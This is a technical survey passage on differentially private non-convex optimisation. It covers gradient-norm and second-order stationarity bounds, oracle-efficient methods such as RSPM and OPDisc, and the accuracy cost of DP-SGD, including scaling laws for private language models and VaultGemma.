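A small gradient on the training data does not guarantee a small gradient on new data. The previous section used stability to get from the loss gap on training data to the loss gap on new data, but Arora and colleagues point out that the same argument does not work for the length of a gradient. The largest difference between the two gradients over all θ is about √(d/n), or 0.1 in the example, which would be much larger than all the other terms.

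Their method for new data therefore uses each record only once. It arranges the steps in a binary tree, so that each gradient estimate is the sum of a few changes over long and short stretches of training. In a round of 1,024 steps, no estimate accumulates more than ten noisy changes, whereas plain SPIDER could accumulate 1,023. The gradient on new data then has length

1/n^(1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(1/2)

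up to logarithmic factors. In the example this is 0.022 + 0.018, so more than half of the bound has nothing to do with privacy.

For generalised linear models, the bound again does not depend on d, even when the loss is not convex, as in some forms of robust regression. Arora and colleagues compress the feature vectors with a random matrix, train a small private model on the result and map its parameters back. The gradient norm on new data is then at most about 1/√n + 1/(nε)^(2/5), or 0.013 in the example. For a general non-convex loss with a billion parameters, the bound would be 0.46 even for the gradient on the training data.

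### Avoiding saddle points

The loss θ₁² − θ₂² is flat at the origin but decreases in both directions along θ₂. Such a point is called a saddle, and gradient descent can stay near it for many steps. The definition of a second-order stationary point excludes saddles like this one by adding a condition on curvature. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most K, a point is second-order α-stationary when its gradient has norm at most α and its curvature in every direction is at least −√(Kα). For K = 1 and α = 0.005, the curvature must be at least about −0.07 in every direction.

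This condition excludes the hump in the two-valley function, where the curvature is about −3.9, but allows the shallower valley. It also allows the plateau at θ = 10, because the curvature there is only −0.0006. The condition is most useful for problems such as matrix sensing, where every local minimum is also a global one.

*Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited* (Ganesh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to find second-order points on the training data at the same rate as first-order ones, (√d/(nε))^(2/3). SPIDER's gradient estimates are accurate on average, but escaping a saddle requires accuracy at every step. Ganesh and colleagues therefore compute a fresh estimate whenever the parameters have moved too far since the last fresh one. This cannot happen very often, because the parameters move far only when the gradients are large and the loss is falling.

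They also claimed a rate for new data, with an exponent of 3/7 on the privacy term. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, found an error in the proof, which treats gradients from small batches as exact when analysing the escape from a saddle point. Correcting the proof without changing the algorithm gives only a weaker condition on the curvature.

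Tao and colleagues' own algorithm relies on the privacy noise to leave the saddle. If the curvature in some direction is −0.1 and the step size is 1, every step multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1.1, so a tiny push from the noise grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. When the gradient looks small, the algorithm saves its position, takes a fixed number of steps and checks how far it has moved. If it has moved far enough, training continues from the new point; otherwise it goes back and tries again. Each attempt to leave a saddle succeeds with probability at least 1/8, so the chance that 35 attempts at a saddle all fail is less than 1%. After 35 failures, the algorithm can therefore return the original point.

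The check uses only parameters that are already private, so it doesn't increase ε. Ganesh and colleagues' method guarantees only that some point along the path qualifies, and the trainer must use part of the privacy budget to find it. But Tao and colleagues' privacy term has an exponent of 2/5, so the term equals 0.040 in the example.

Liu and Talwar (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Size for Privately Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, repair the error and improve the exponent to 1/2. This matches the first-order rate on new data, so excluding saddles costs nothing extra in the rate. They make two main changes:

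- **Batch size.** A fixed batch needs enough noise for the longest step the algorithm might take, even when the actual step is short. Liu and Talwar make the batch proportional to the length of the step, which keeps one record's influence constant. Long steps use more data, but they also lower the loss more.
- **Escape.** Near a possible saddle, the algorithm estimates the matrix of second derivatives and uses it to update the gradient for several steps. Repeated multiplication by this matrix amplifies movement along the direction that curves downwards most.

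*Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) extends the second-order rates for both training data and new data to problems with an inner maximisation.

### Bounding the loss with the exponential mechanism

The exponential mechanism can bound the loss itself without convexity, if running time does not matter. Suppose the parameters lie in a set of diameter 1. The trainer covers the set with a grid of spacing about d/(nε), which takes up to (2nε/d)^d points, and applies the mechanism to those points. The excess loss from choosing privately among N candidates is about ln N/(nε). Here ln N is d times a logarithm, so the excess empirical risk is of order

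d/(nε)

up to that logarithm. This is 0.01 in the example, or 0.23 with the constants and the logarithm in the version used by Lowy, Ullman and Wright (2024), in *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately*. The proof compares losses only at grid points, so the shape of the loss between them hardly matters. But the grid has about 10^2,301 points, far too many to list.

The rate d/(nε) is nearly the best possible, even for (ε, δ)-privacy. Allowing a small δ therefore does not improve the rate by the factor of √d seen for convex losses, however much computation the trainer uses.

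Ganesh and colleagues prove an upper bound of about d/(nε) + √(d/n) for new data, and a nearly matching lower bound. The second term, 0.1 in the example, would remain even without privacy. The minimum of a non-convex loss can lie in any one of exponentially many unrelated valleys. Finding the lowest valley is like flipping each of k coins n times and picking the one that seems least likely to land heads. The chosen coin's probability of heads can exceed the lowest by about √(ln k/n).

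Ganesh and colleagues also give a polynomial-time sampler, but its guarantee is very weak. It draws θ with density proportional to exp(−β·L(θ; D)) times a regularising factor. The exponential mechanism in the previous section used β = εn/2, which is 50,000 in the example and strongly favours low losses. Because deep valleys in the loss can trap the sampler, the privacy proof holds only for β up to order ε·ln(nd), or about 18. The bound on the excess loss is then about d/(ε ln n). For 1,000 parameters this is 87, although the excess loss cannot exceed 1. Even with a single parameter, halving the bound would require squaring the number of records.

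An accurate but slow sampler can still improve the theory of stationary points. SPIDER's bound is proportional to the cube root of F, the loss gap at the start. Lowy and colleagues spend half of ε on the exponential mechanism to find a good starting point and the other half on SPIDER. With F reduced to about d/(nε), the gradient on the training data has length

d^(2/3)/(nε)

This is 0.001 in the example and beats SPIDER alone whenever d is below nε. The argument against exponents above 2/3 does not apply, because the exponential mechanism does not use noisy gradients. In a simulation with 100 records and 100 parameters, Lowy and colleagues used DP-SGD for the first stage instead. The combination found flatter points than DP-SGD or SPIDER alone for ε up to 1, but showed no clear benefit at 2 or 4.

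### When a small gradient does mean a small loss

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the slope to be steep wherever the loss is high. A loss with minimum L* satisfies it with constant μ > 0 if, for every θ,

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ)

Every strongly convex loss meets this condition, and so do some non-convex ones. The function θ² + 3 sin²θ curves downwards in places, but its slope is zero only at the minimum, and it satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17. The two-valley function fails the condition because its slope is also zero at the bottom of the shallower valley, which is not the global minimum.

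Under this condition, noisy gradient descent does much better than the basic rate. Taking η = 1/M in the earlier inequality and replacing the squared gradient by the loss gap gives

expected gap after the step ≤ (1 − μ/M) · current gap + ds²/(2M)

Each step now removes a fixed fraction of the gap, so a logarithmic number of steps is enough and each needs little noise. The excess empirical risk is about d/(n²ε²) for constant μ and M, the same as for strongly convex losses. No private method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the lower bound for strongly convex losses also applies here.

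In the example, with M = F = 1, μ = 0.1 and c = 8.4, the inequality guarantees a gap of at most about 0.004 after 60 steps. Estimating the error from the rate alone gives 10⁻⁷, which is far too optimistic. The inequality still bounds the loss, which the general theory cannot do in polynomial time.

*Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization under the KL Condition with Optimal Rates* (2023) covers a wider class of losses, those that satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the gap between the loss and its minimum is at most a constant times ‖∇L‖^k. For k between 1 and 2, the excess risk is about (√d/(nε))^k. Lowy and colleagues also show that DP-SGD achieves the same √d/(nε) rate for quasar-convex losses as for convex ones. The downhill direction of a quasar-convex loss always points at least partly towards a global minimiser.

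Neural networks with many more parameters than they need often satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, at least in part of the parameter space. A trainer would still have to know that the noisy training path stays in that part and that μ is not tiny. If either assumption is wrong, the model may be less accurate than the guarantee states.

### Where the bounds do not meet

The table compares the best upper bounds with the lower bounds for n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. Every entry assumes that the loss has a bounded slope, and the entries for gradients also assume that it is smooth. The upper bounds that allow any running time also assume that a good minimiser lies within a bounded set, and the 0.023 figure assumes that the curvature changes at a bounded rate.

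| Quantity | Upper bound, polynomial time | Upper bound, any running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, training data | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Gradient, new data | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0035 |
| Excess loss, training data | none below 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Excess loss, new data | none below 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The figure of 0.023 comes from Lowy and colleagues' warm start for new data. It relies on the flawed 2023 analysis, but Liu and Talwar state that their repair recovers the claimed rate. With d and ε fixed, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, which is the best possible rate even without privacy.

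The best achievable accuracy is still unknown for gradients, whereas for excess loss the open problem is computation. The lower bound on the gradient norm over the training data, √d/(nε), comes from a convex loss whose minimiser is the mean of the data, so it does not reflect any difficulty that non-convexity adds. Arora and colleagues proved that this bound can be attained for convex losses. Lowy and colleagues believe it can also be attained for non-convex losses, but doubt that a better warm start would be enough, because the exponential mechanism is already nearly optimal for that stage.

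In February 2026, Xu and colleagues published a comparison of methods that lists the same polynomial-time rates as above. The exponent is 2/3 on the training data, and the rate on new data is 1/n^(1/3) plus a term with exponent 1/2.

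## Oracle-efficient methods: private learning through a non-private optimiser

The exponential mechanism can give accurate models without convexity, but it has to score every candidate, and the grid in the previous section had about 10^2,301 of them. People who do not need privacy often solve non-convex problems with integer-programming solvers, which search for the best solution whose variables are whole numbers. These solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but they are often fast on real data. Research on oracle-efficient methods assumes a solver that always returns an exact minimiser, and studies how much harder the problem becomes when the result must also be private. Such a solver is much more powerful than the oracles in Menart and Nikolov, which only supply gradients.

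This assumption is safe to rely on for accuracy, which the trainer can test on the finished model, but not for privacy, because no test can confirm that a privacy guarantee holds.

### RSPM: hiding records among random examples

In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) proposed Report Separator-Perturbed Min (RSPM), a method for training classifiers to make as few mistakes as possible. This problem is non-convex and hard even for linear classifiers.

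RSPM needs a separator set, a fixed list of m examples such that any two classifiers under consideration disagree on at least one of them. Suppose a clinic wants a rule of the form "high risk if the patient has all of these symptoms", chosen from d possible symptoms, which gives 2^d possible rules. A set of d invented patients, each of whom lacks a different symptom and has all the others, is a separator set for these rules. A rule classes the patient without symptom j as low risk exactly when the rule includes j, so its classifications of the d patients identify it completely.

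The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a random weight for each example in the separator set from the Laplace distribution with scale 2m/ε.
2. Add these examples to the real records, which all have weight 1.
3. Call the solver once and publish the classifier with the lowest total weighted error.

The invented examples can have any fixed labels, because a negative weight rewards a mistake on an example, which is equivalent to flipping its label and making the weight positive.

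To see why the output is private, suppose the solver returns classifier A for some dataset and some set of weights. Replacing one record can reduce A's lead over any other classifier by at most 2. Now change every weight by 2 in the direction that favours A. This increases A's lead by 2 for each invented example on which the two classifiers disagree, and they disagree on at least one. The solver therefore still returns A on the new dataset. Changing one weight by 2 alters its probability density by a factor of at most e^(ε/m), so changing all m weights alters their joint density by a factor of at most e^ε.

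Neel and colleagues give a noise scale of m/ε, which is enough for adding or removing a record but not for the replace-one definition they use.

The absolute values of the m weights add up to 2m²/ε on average, and the noise can change a comparison between two classifiers by at most that sum. The expected excess error is therefore at most 2m²/(nε). With 50 symptoms, 100,000 patients and ε = 1, this bound is 0.05, or five percentage points. The exponential mechanism would guarantee about 0.0007, but it would have to score 10¹⁵ rules. With Gaussian weights, the error grows with m^1.5 instead of m², but δ is no longer zero.

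Linear classifiers whose d weights are all −1 or 1 have a separator set of size d. Decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, need about d² examples. No finite separator set exists for classifiers with arbitrary real-valued weights, because m examples can distinguish at most 2^m classifiers.

RSPM can also help generate synthetic data. In each round of a simulated game, one player proposes synthetic records, and the other uses RSPM to find a statistic on which those records differ most from the real ones. After enough rounds, the synthetic records approximately match the real ones on every statistic in the class. For all 2^d combinations of d yes-or-no features, the error is of order d^(11/8)/√(nε). The best methods that ignore running time achieve d^(3/4)/√(nε).

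### OPDisc: tilting a discrete problem

*Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for a separator set. Its method, OPDisc, is a version of objective perturbation for parameters on a grid or in any other set whose points are at least τ apart. The parameter vectors must have length at most R, and the loss on one record must differ between two vectors by at most G times the distance between them. The loss need not be convex or even continuous. If it always lies between 0 and 1, G = 1/τ is large enough, so the method can minimise the number of classification mistakes directly.

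Adding a random linear term, as in ordinary objective perturbation, does not protect privacy in a discrete problem. Suppose a single parameter θ can be 0, 1 or 2, with summed losses of 10, 9 and 10, and the perturbation subtracts ηθ, where η is random. The middle value has the lowest perturbed loss whenever η is between −1 and 1. If replacing one record raises the middle loss to 10, the middle value is never the unique minimiser. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100, the probability of publishing θ = 1 therefore falls from 0.8% to zero, so δ is at least 0.008. Reducing this bound to 10⁻⁵ would require a standard deviation of about 80,000.

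OPDisc avoids this by mapping the parameters onto a sphere in one more dimension:

π(θ) = (θ/R, √(1 − ‖θ‖²/R²))

With R = 2, the values 0, 1 and 2 become the points (0, 1), (0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0) on a circle. The middle point now bulges outwards from the line between the other two, so there is always some tilt for which it wins. The algorithm is:

1. Draw a vector η of d + 1 independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ = 7GR²√(ln(1/δ))/(τε).
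2. Call the solver once to minimise the summed loss minus ηᵀπ(θ).
3. Publish the minimiser.

As with RSPM, the proof looks for a small change in the noise that cancels the effect of replacing a record.

1. Suppose θ̂ wins on D with noise η. For the neighbouring dataset D′, use the noise η + c·π(θ̂) instead.
2. Let v be any rival. Replacing a record reduces θ̂'s lead over v by at most 2G‖θ̂ − v‖.
3. The extra noise lowers the objective by c at θ̂ and by c·π(θ̂)ᵀπ(v) at v. Since π(θ̂) and π(v) both have length 1, θ̂ gains (c/2)‖π(θ̂) − π(v)‖² on its rival. The mapping shrinks distances by a factor of at most R, so the gain is at least c‖θ̂ − v‖²/(2R²).
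4. The gain covers the loss if c is at least 4GR²/‖θ̂ − v‖. All rivals are at least τ away, so c = 4GR²/τ is enough.
5. Every noise vector that produces θ̂ from D therefore has a counterpart for D′ at a distance of 4GR²/τ, and the Gaussian noise is strong enough to hide a shift of that length.

Step 3 fails if the vectors have different lengths. Without the mapping, shifting the noise towards θ̂ = 1 would lower the objective by c at 1 but by 2c at the competing point 2. On the circle, the same shift lowers the objective by c at the first point and by only c/2 at the second.

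The paper's formula for the shift gives 2GR²/τ, half the length the proof requires. The privacy guarantee still holds, because the paper's σ is large enough for the full 4GR²/τ.

With probability 1 − β, the excess average loss is at most

14GR²·√(2(d + 1)·ln(4/β)·ln(1/δ))/(nτε)

For linear classifiers on a grid of spacing τ inside a ball of radius 1, OPDisc's bound is of order √d/(τ²nε), compared with d^1.5/(τ^1.5·nε) for RSPM, so OPDisc has the better bound when τ is above 1/d². A finer grid contains better classifiers but needs more noise.

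### The test on census data

Neel and colleagues tested both methods on a balanced subset of Adult that contained all 7,841 people who earn more than $50,000 and an equal number of others, 15,682 in total. Splitting the categories into yes-or-no columns turned seven features into 23 columns. For OPDisc, the 23 weights were whole numbers and formed a vector of length at most √23, so the settings were τ = 1, G = 1 and R² = 23, with δ = 1/n².

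The integer program gives each record i a variable eᵢ that is 0 or 1, and requires yᵢ·θᵀxᵢ + c·eᵢ > 0, where xᵢ contains the features, yᵢ is the label (−1 or 1), and c is a large constant. This constraint forces eᵢ to be 1 if the classifier misclassifies record i, and lets it be 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the sum of the eᵢ, which counts the mistakes, plus the noise term.

At these settings and a failure probability of 0.05, the error bound is about 1.3/ε. At ε = 1 the bound is uninformative, since the error rate cannot exceed 1. A direct calculation from the length of the noise vector gives about 0.54/ε, which at ε = 1 is still useless for a balanced dataset, where random guessing has an error rate of 0.5.

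The measured accuracy was much better than the bound. Averaged over 15 runs at each ε, both methods clearly beat logistic regression trained with DP-SGD, and OPDisc was consistently more accurate than RSPM. The setup favoured logistic regression, because Neel and colleagues chose the seven features to suit it and tuned its training settings at every ε. But the advantage may be limited to small datasets. On the full Adult data, Redberg and colleagues' private logistic regression at ε = 1 came within about 1.2 percentage points of the non-private accuracy reported by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

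The comparison between OPDisc and RSPM is also less clear than it looks. OPDisc could choose weights from −4 to 4, while RSPM was limited to −1, 0 and 1. The integer program printed for RSPM also replaces the separator examples with one linear noise term per weight. This is the plain tilt that fails for middle values, so the privacy proof for RSPM does not cover it. The program for OPDisc has a gap too, because the solver pushes the variable for the extra coordinate onto the sphere only when the corresponding noise value is positive, which happens in half of all draws. If the code follows the printed programs, the measured accuracies are for slightly different algorithms from those in the proofs.

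The commercial solver, Gurobi, eventually solved every problem. It was often faster than training the logistic regression but occasionally took very long. Problems with more than about 30 features proved difficult, so the method is far from practical for models with thousands of parameters.

### OPSamp: averaging many solutions

A grid is unnatural for many models. For continuous parameters, Neel and colleagues propose OPSamp, which combines objective and output perturbation:

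1. Draw many independent random tilts and call the solver once for each.
2. Average the solutions.
3. Add Laplace noise to each coordinate of the average and publish the result.

The average solution over many random tilts hardly changes when one record is replaced. In the earlier two-valley example with about 100,000 records, replacing one record could move the minimiser from about 1 to about −1. Suppose we tilt the summed loss by subtracting ηθ, with η drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1,000. Replacing a record then changes which valley contains the minimiser only if η falls in a certain interval of width 0.6, which has probability at most 0.0006. The expected solution therefore moves by about 0.0012. The tilt raises the average loss by at most 0.03 in expectation, so it reduces accuracy only slightly.

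The privacy proof uses a general version of this argument, which Suggala and Netrapalli developed for online learning. The loss must be Lipschitz but need not be convex. The solver can be slightly inaccurate, provided the trainer knows an upper bound on its error.

Accuracy, however, depends on convexity. If some solutions are near −1 and others near 1, their average may be close to 0, at the peak between the two minima. This cannot happen with a convex loss, because the loss at the average is never higher than the average of the losses. A trainer can still run OPSamp on a non-convex loss and measure how well the result performs.

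Even for convex losses, the guarantee is weak. With the slope and diameter both at most 1, the stated excess loss is of order d^(5/4)/√(nε), whereas the best private methods achieve √d/(nε). For ten parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, these expressions equal about 0.056 and 0.00003. OPSamp's advantage over standard objective perturbation is that it allows losses with kinks.

The actual guarantee is weaker still, because the accuracy proof uses the size of one Laplace draw in place of the total size of d draws. Correcting this gives d^(7/4)/√(nε), or 0.18 in the example. The privacy proof has a similar error. It uses a limit on each coordinate of the average as a limit on the sum over all coordinates. Making d² times as many solver calls fixes this. Even before this increase, the method's formula requires nearly 40 million calls in the two-valley example to keep the average within 0.0012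 of its expected value at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### When the solver fails

The most serious objection to all three methods is that a faulty solver can destroy the privacy guarantee. Suppose a solver fails on a dataset because of one unusual record and returns a default classifier. Anyone who sees the default learns that the record was probably present. The noise does not prevent this leak, because the proofs assume that the published classifier is the minimiser.

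Some solvers can at least prove that a solution is optimal. A branch-and-bound solver divides the possible solutions into groups and calculates a lower bound on the loss within each. The proof is complete once no group's bound is below the loss of the best solution found so far. If the solver runs out of time first, it reports failure.

A certificate alone does not restore privacy, because the failure itself may depend on one record. Nor can the trainer simply measure how often the solver fails and stop if the rate is too high, because one record could change the rate from 0 to 100%. Neel and colleagues therefore propose a more elaborate repair:

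1. Split the data at random into K parts.
2. Run the private method many times on each part, with a very small ε. A part passes only if every run succeeds.
3. Add noise to the number of parts that pass, and stop if the result is too low.
4. Otherwise, publish the result of a random run from a random part that passed.

Each record belongs to one part, so it can change the count by at most 1, which the noise hides. The harder problem is that a record could determine whether its own part passes. If only that part could produce a certain classifier, publishing that classifier would reveal the record. The very small ε in step 2 prevents this by making the output depend so little on the data that all the parts produce any given result with similar probability, even though they share no records.

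The repair works for any certifying solver, however badly it performs, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. For 100,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem's constants give 967 parts of about 103 records each. Each part needs 23 million runs, for a total of 22 billion solver calls, and each run has an ε of only 0.0075. RSPM with 50 symptoms would then draw weights of scale 13,000 to protect 103 records, so the result would be pure noise.

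The proof also requires pure privacy in step 2, so it covers RSPM with Laplace weights but not OPDisc with Gaussian noise. The later paper nevertheless says that the repair applies to its methods.

Training a neural network provides no certificate, because gradient descent gives no useful lower bound on the loss elsewhere in the parameter space. This holds even for a network that fits its training data perfectly. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, but these methods minimise the loss plus a random term, and nobody knows the minimum of that sum. DP-SGD avoids this problem because its privacy proof covers every step, whether or not training succeeds.

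Other methods have privacy proofs that do not depend on the solver. DualQuery, a 2014 method for synthetic data, gives the solver only problems that contain no private data, so a solver failure can reduce accuracy but not privacy. Its running time is proportional to the number of statistics, so it cannot handle exponentially large classes of them. PATE, from 2016, trains many models on separate parts of the data and releases noisy majority votes on individual predictions. One record can affect only one model's vote, even if training fails. PATE works for neural networks, but it produces a limited number of predictions rather than a model. To get a model, the trainer needs unlabelled public data that the votes can label.

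### Problems that a solver cannot make private

Even with a perfect optimiser, some classifiers that are easy to learn without privacy cannot be learned privately. One example is the class of classifiers that answer "yes" whenever a number exceeds some threshold. No differentially private algorithm can learn this class over the real numbers, however much time it has.

For a finite class of N classifiers, the exponential mechanism always works in principle, with an error of about ln N/(nε). Neel and colleagues show that solver-based methods may not be able to match this error. They consider private methods that, like RSPM, add random noise to the loss and return the exact minimiser of the result. A learner can also use such a method for online learning, choosing a classifier before each new record arrives. The learner reruns the method on all past records, and privacy ensures that its choice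 changes little from one round to the next. But Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that for some classes, online learning with a solver takes time of order √N. For some classes, therefore, an efficient private method of this kind must add noise that grows as a power of N rather than with ln N.

OPDisc can achieve an error of order (ln N)^1.5/(nε) without contradicting the theorem because it uses a stronger solver. A trainer would number the N classifiers in binary and treat the digits as parameters. OPDisc's solver must then minimise the loss plus an arbitrary linear function of those digits, while the solver in the theorem can only reweight examples.

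The definition of oracle efficiency is also rather permissive. If the learning problem is NP-hard, a trainer can encode other hard problems as artificial datasets and pass them to the solver. Neel and colleagues note that this allows sampling from the exponential mechanism itself. But a solver that is fast on real data may be too slow to be useful on these artificial datasets. They suggest that a better definition would require the solver to succeed only on data like the trainer's own. They also conjecture that some problems can be learned privately, but not with an efficient number of solver calls.

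*Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes* (2025) continues work on classes with some form of separation, studying solver-based methods for both online and private learning. It measures running time as the number of solver calls multiplied by the number of examples in each, so a method cannot appear fast by making a few very large calls.

### Replacing the separator set with public data

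Unlabelled public data can remove both the need for a separator set and the impossibility result for thresholds. Block, Bun and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data*, prove that any class that is learnable without privacy then becomes privately learnable with a polynomial number of records and solver calls. Their method for classification is a variant of RSPM:

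1. Take m public examples, label them by coin flips and give them random weights of scale 2m/ε.
2. Add them to the private records and call the solver.
3. Keep only the solution's predictions on the public examples. Call the solver again to find any classifier that makes the same predictions, and publish that one.

Some classifiers may agree on every public example, but this is harmless because step 3 gives them the same output. The RSPM argument covers any two classifiers that disagree on at least one. In the threshold problem, 100 public numbers divide the line into 101 intervals. The method chooses an interval privately, then sets the exact threshold within it using only public information.

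Earlier methods with public data needed few records, but they listed candidates whose number grew exponentially with the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity. Block and colleagues avoid the list but need far more data. The table gives the number of private records needed for an excess error of α with a class of VC dimension d, leaving out constants and logarithms. For real-valued functions, d is a similar measure of complexity. The example uses d = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 1.

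| Setting | Records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | d/α² | 1,000 |
| Classification, Gaussian weights | d²/(εα⁴) | 1 million |
| Classification, Laplace weights | d²/(εα⁵) | 10 million |
| Convex class of functions | d/(εα⁵) | 1 million |
| Any class of functions | d/(ε³α¹⁴) | 10¹⁵ |

The last row comes from a method much like OPSamp. It averages the solutions of many randomly perturbed problems, adds noise to the average's predictions on the public examples, and uses the solver to find the function in the class closest to those noisy predictions. For convex classes, in which any average of two functions also belongs to the class, a strongly convex regulariser replaces the random perturbations, so two solver calls are enough.

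The general method is private for any bounded loss and needs a convex loss only for accuracy. The method for convex classes needs a convex loss for its privacy proof, but not for accuracy.

The public data need not come from exactly the same population as the private data. If a kind of record is up to ten times as common among the private data as among the public data, the methods still work but need more records. The privacy guarantee holds even if the populations differ completely, though accuracy suffers.

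These methods still depend on a correct solver. Block and colleagues say that the repair by Neel and colleagues can protect the pure-privacy versions of the classification and convex methods with minimal loss of accuracy. That seems optimistic for datasets of ordinary size, because the repair splits 100,000 records into parts of about 103 each.

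## What DP-SGD costs in neural networks and language models

Solver-based methods have so far handled only a few dozen parameters, and the theorems for non-convex losses do not predict how accurate a trained network will be. Researchers therefore have to train a large model privately to find out how much accuracy it loses. Almost all of them use DP-SGD or a close variant.

### Image classifiers

Abadi and colleagues trained networks with DP-SGD on handwritten digits and small photographs in 2016. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without extra data, up from a previous best of 71.7%. They used a 40-layer network and careful tuning, although some researchers had argued that large networks would suffer most from the noise. Without privacy, the same type of network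 exceeds 95%. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of everyday object. In *Position* (2022, since updated), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini put the best private accuracy without pretraining at 39.4% for ε = 8. Non-private training on the same images reaches at least 86.7%.

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 with a different algorithm, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. This would close much of the gap on CIFAR-10 if the new algorithm's privacy proof is correct, but mistakes in such proofs are common. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, therefore run a leaderboard that lists each result as unverified until someone has reproduced it and checked the proof.

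### Scaling laws for private language models

Large language models are too expensive for trial and error, so their developers rely on scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's loss from the resources used in training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues fitted such curves for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, in seven sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. The runs used DP-Adam for 128,000 steps, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens each. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct hidden token, so a loss of 2.81 corresponds to a typical p of 6%.

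Each of these runs used a fixed noise-to-batch ratio rather than a target ε. McKenna and colleagues tried 18 ratios, plus training without noise. They then used a privacy accountant to find which combinations of ε, dataset size, batch size and steps would produce each ratio. A ratio of 10⁻⁵, for example, can come from σ = 1 with batches of 100,000 or from σ = 2 with batches of 200,000. The method assumes that both give the same loss after the same number of steps, so the results of one training run can be used for many combinations of σ and batch size.

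The loss depends on three quantities:

- **Steps.** For a given model and noise level, the loss after T steps is close to E + A/T^α, where E, A and α are fitted constants. It falls quickly at first and then flattens out towards E.
- **Noise-to-batch ratio.** The loss follows an S-shaped curve. In the best-fitting formula, the loss added by noise is about 3% of its maximum at a ratio of 10⁻⁶, a third at 10⁻⁴ and 90% at 10⁻².
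- **Model size.** Larger models have a lower loss without noise, but noise hurts them slightly more. By the same formula, a model with 100 times as many parameters loses about 38% more to the same noise-to-batch ratio.

McKenna and colleagues based their main results on interpolation between the measured losses, because no simple formula fitted the effect of noise well.

The best private model is small because a larger model leaves less computation for large batches. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling the model's size on a fixed compute budget halves the number of training tokens. Without privacy, dividing those tokens into fewer, larger batches makes little difference up to a certain batch size. Private training benefits from larger batches because they make the averaged gradient less noisy, until σ has to grow in proportion to the batch size.

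For N people and T steps, this happens at a batch size of roughly N·√(ε/T). With ten million people, ε = 4 and 11,000 steps, the formula gives about 190,000 sequences, close to the best batch size in the fitted results. The table gives the best configurations at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, assuming each person contributes one sequence. Each row uses about the most computation that was still worthwhile.

| People | Loss | Parameters | Batch size | Steps | Tokens per parameter |
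|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.65 | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 | 850 |
| 1 million | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 4,100 |
| 10 million | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| 100 million | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 150,000 |

The usual advice for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, which for 10²² operations gives a model of about ten billion parameters. The best private model with the same compute has about 100 million. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the choices were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those without privacy.

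Training on data from ten times as many people can make up for an ε that is 16 times smaller. One million people's data at ε = 64 gives a loss of 2.82, and ten million people's data at ε = 4 gives 2.81. Similarly, the loss is 1.66 both with ten million people at ε = 64 and with 100 million at ε = 4. More computation is a poor substitute for more data or a larger ε. When the dataset and ε are fixed, extra computation eventually stops helping, whereas non-private models keep improving.

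For data from ten million people and a compute budget of 10¹⁹ operations, a recipe for non-private training calls for a model with 335 million parameters and batches of about 1,300. McKenna and colleagues found that this configuration performed very badly with DP-SGD at most values of ε. A configuration chosen by their method matched the best of three fixed recipes with a fifth of the computation.

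The table's figures for large batches are predictions, because all the main runs used batches of 1,024 sequences. In a separate check at fixed noise-to-batch ratios, batches of 128 sometimes gave a lower loss than batches of 8,192, and McKenna and colleagues could not explain why. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost identically, which gives some support to the predictions for larger sizes. The extrapolation also treats each pass over the data as if it brought new text, so it suits training that protects whole users, each with plenty of text, better than training that reuses the same sequences.

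### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. When it was released in 2025, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have been released as of early December 2026.

The training data were the 13 trillion tokens used for Gemma 2, an earlier non-private model. Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The noise-to-batch ratio was 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With a billion parameters, the noise vector is then about 0.04 times as long as the clipping norm. With σ = 1 and batches of 1,000, it would be 32 times as long as the clipping norm.

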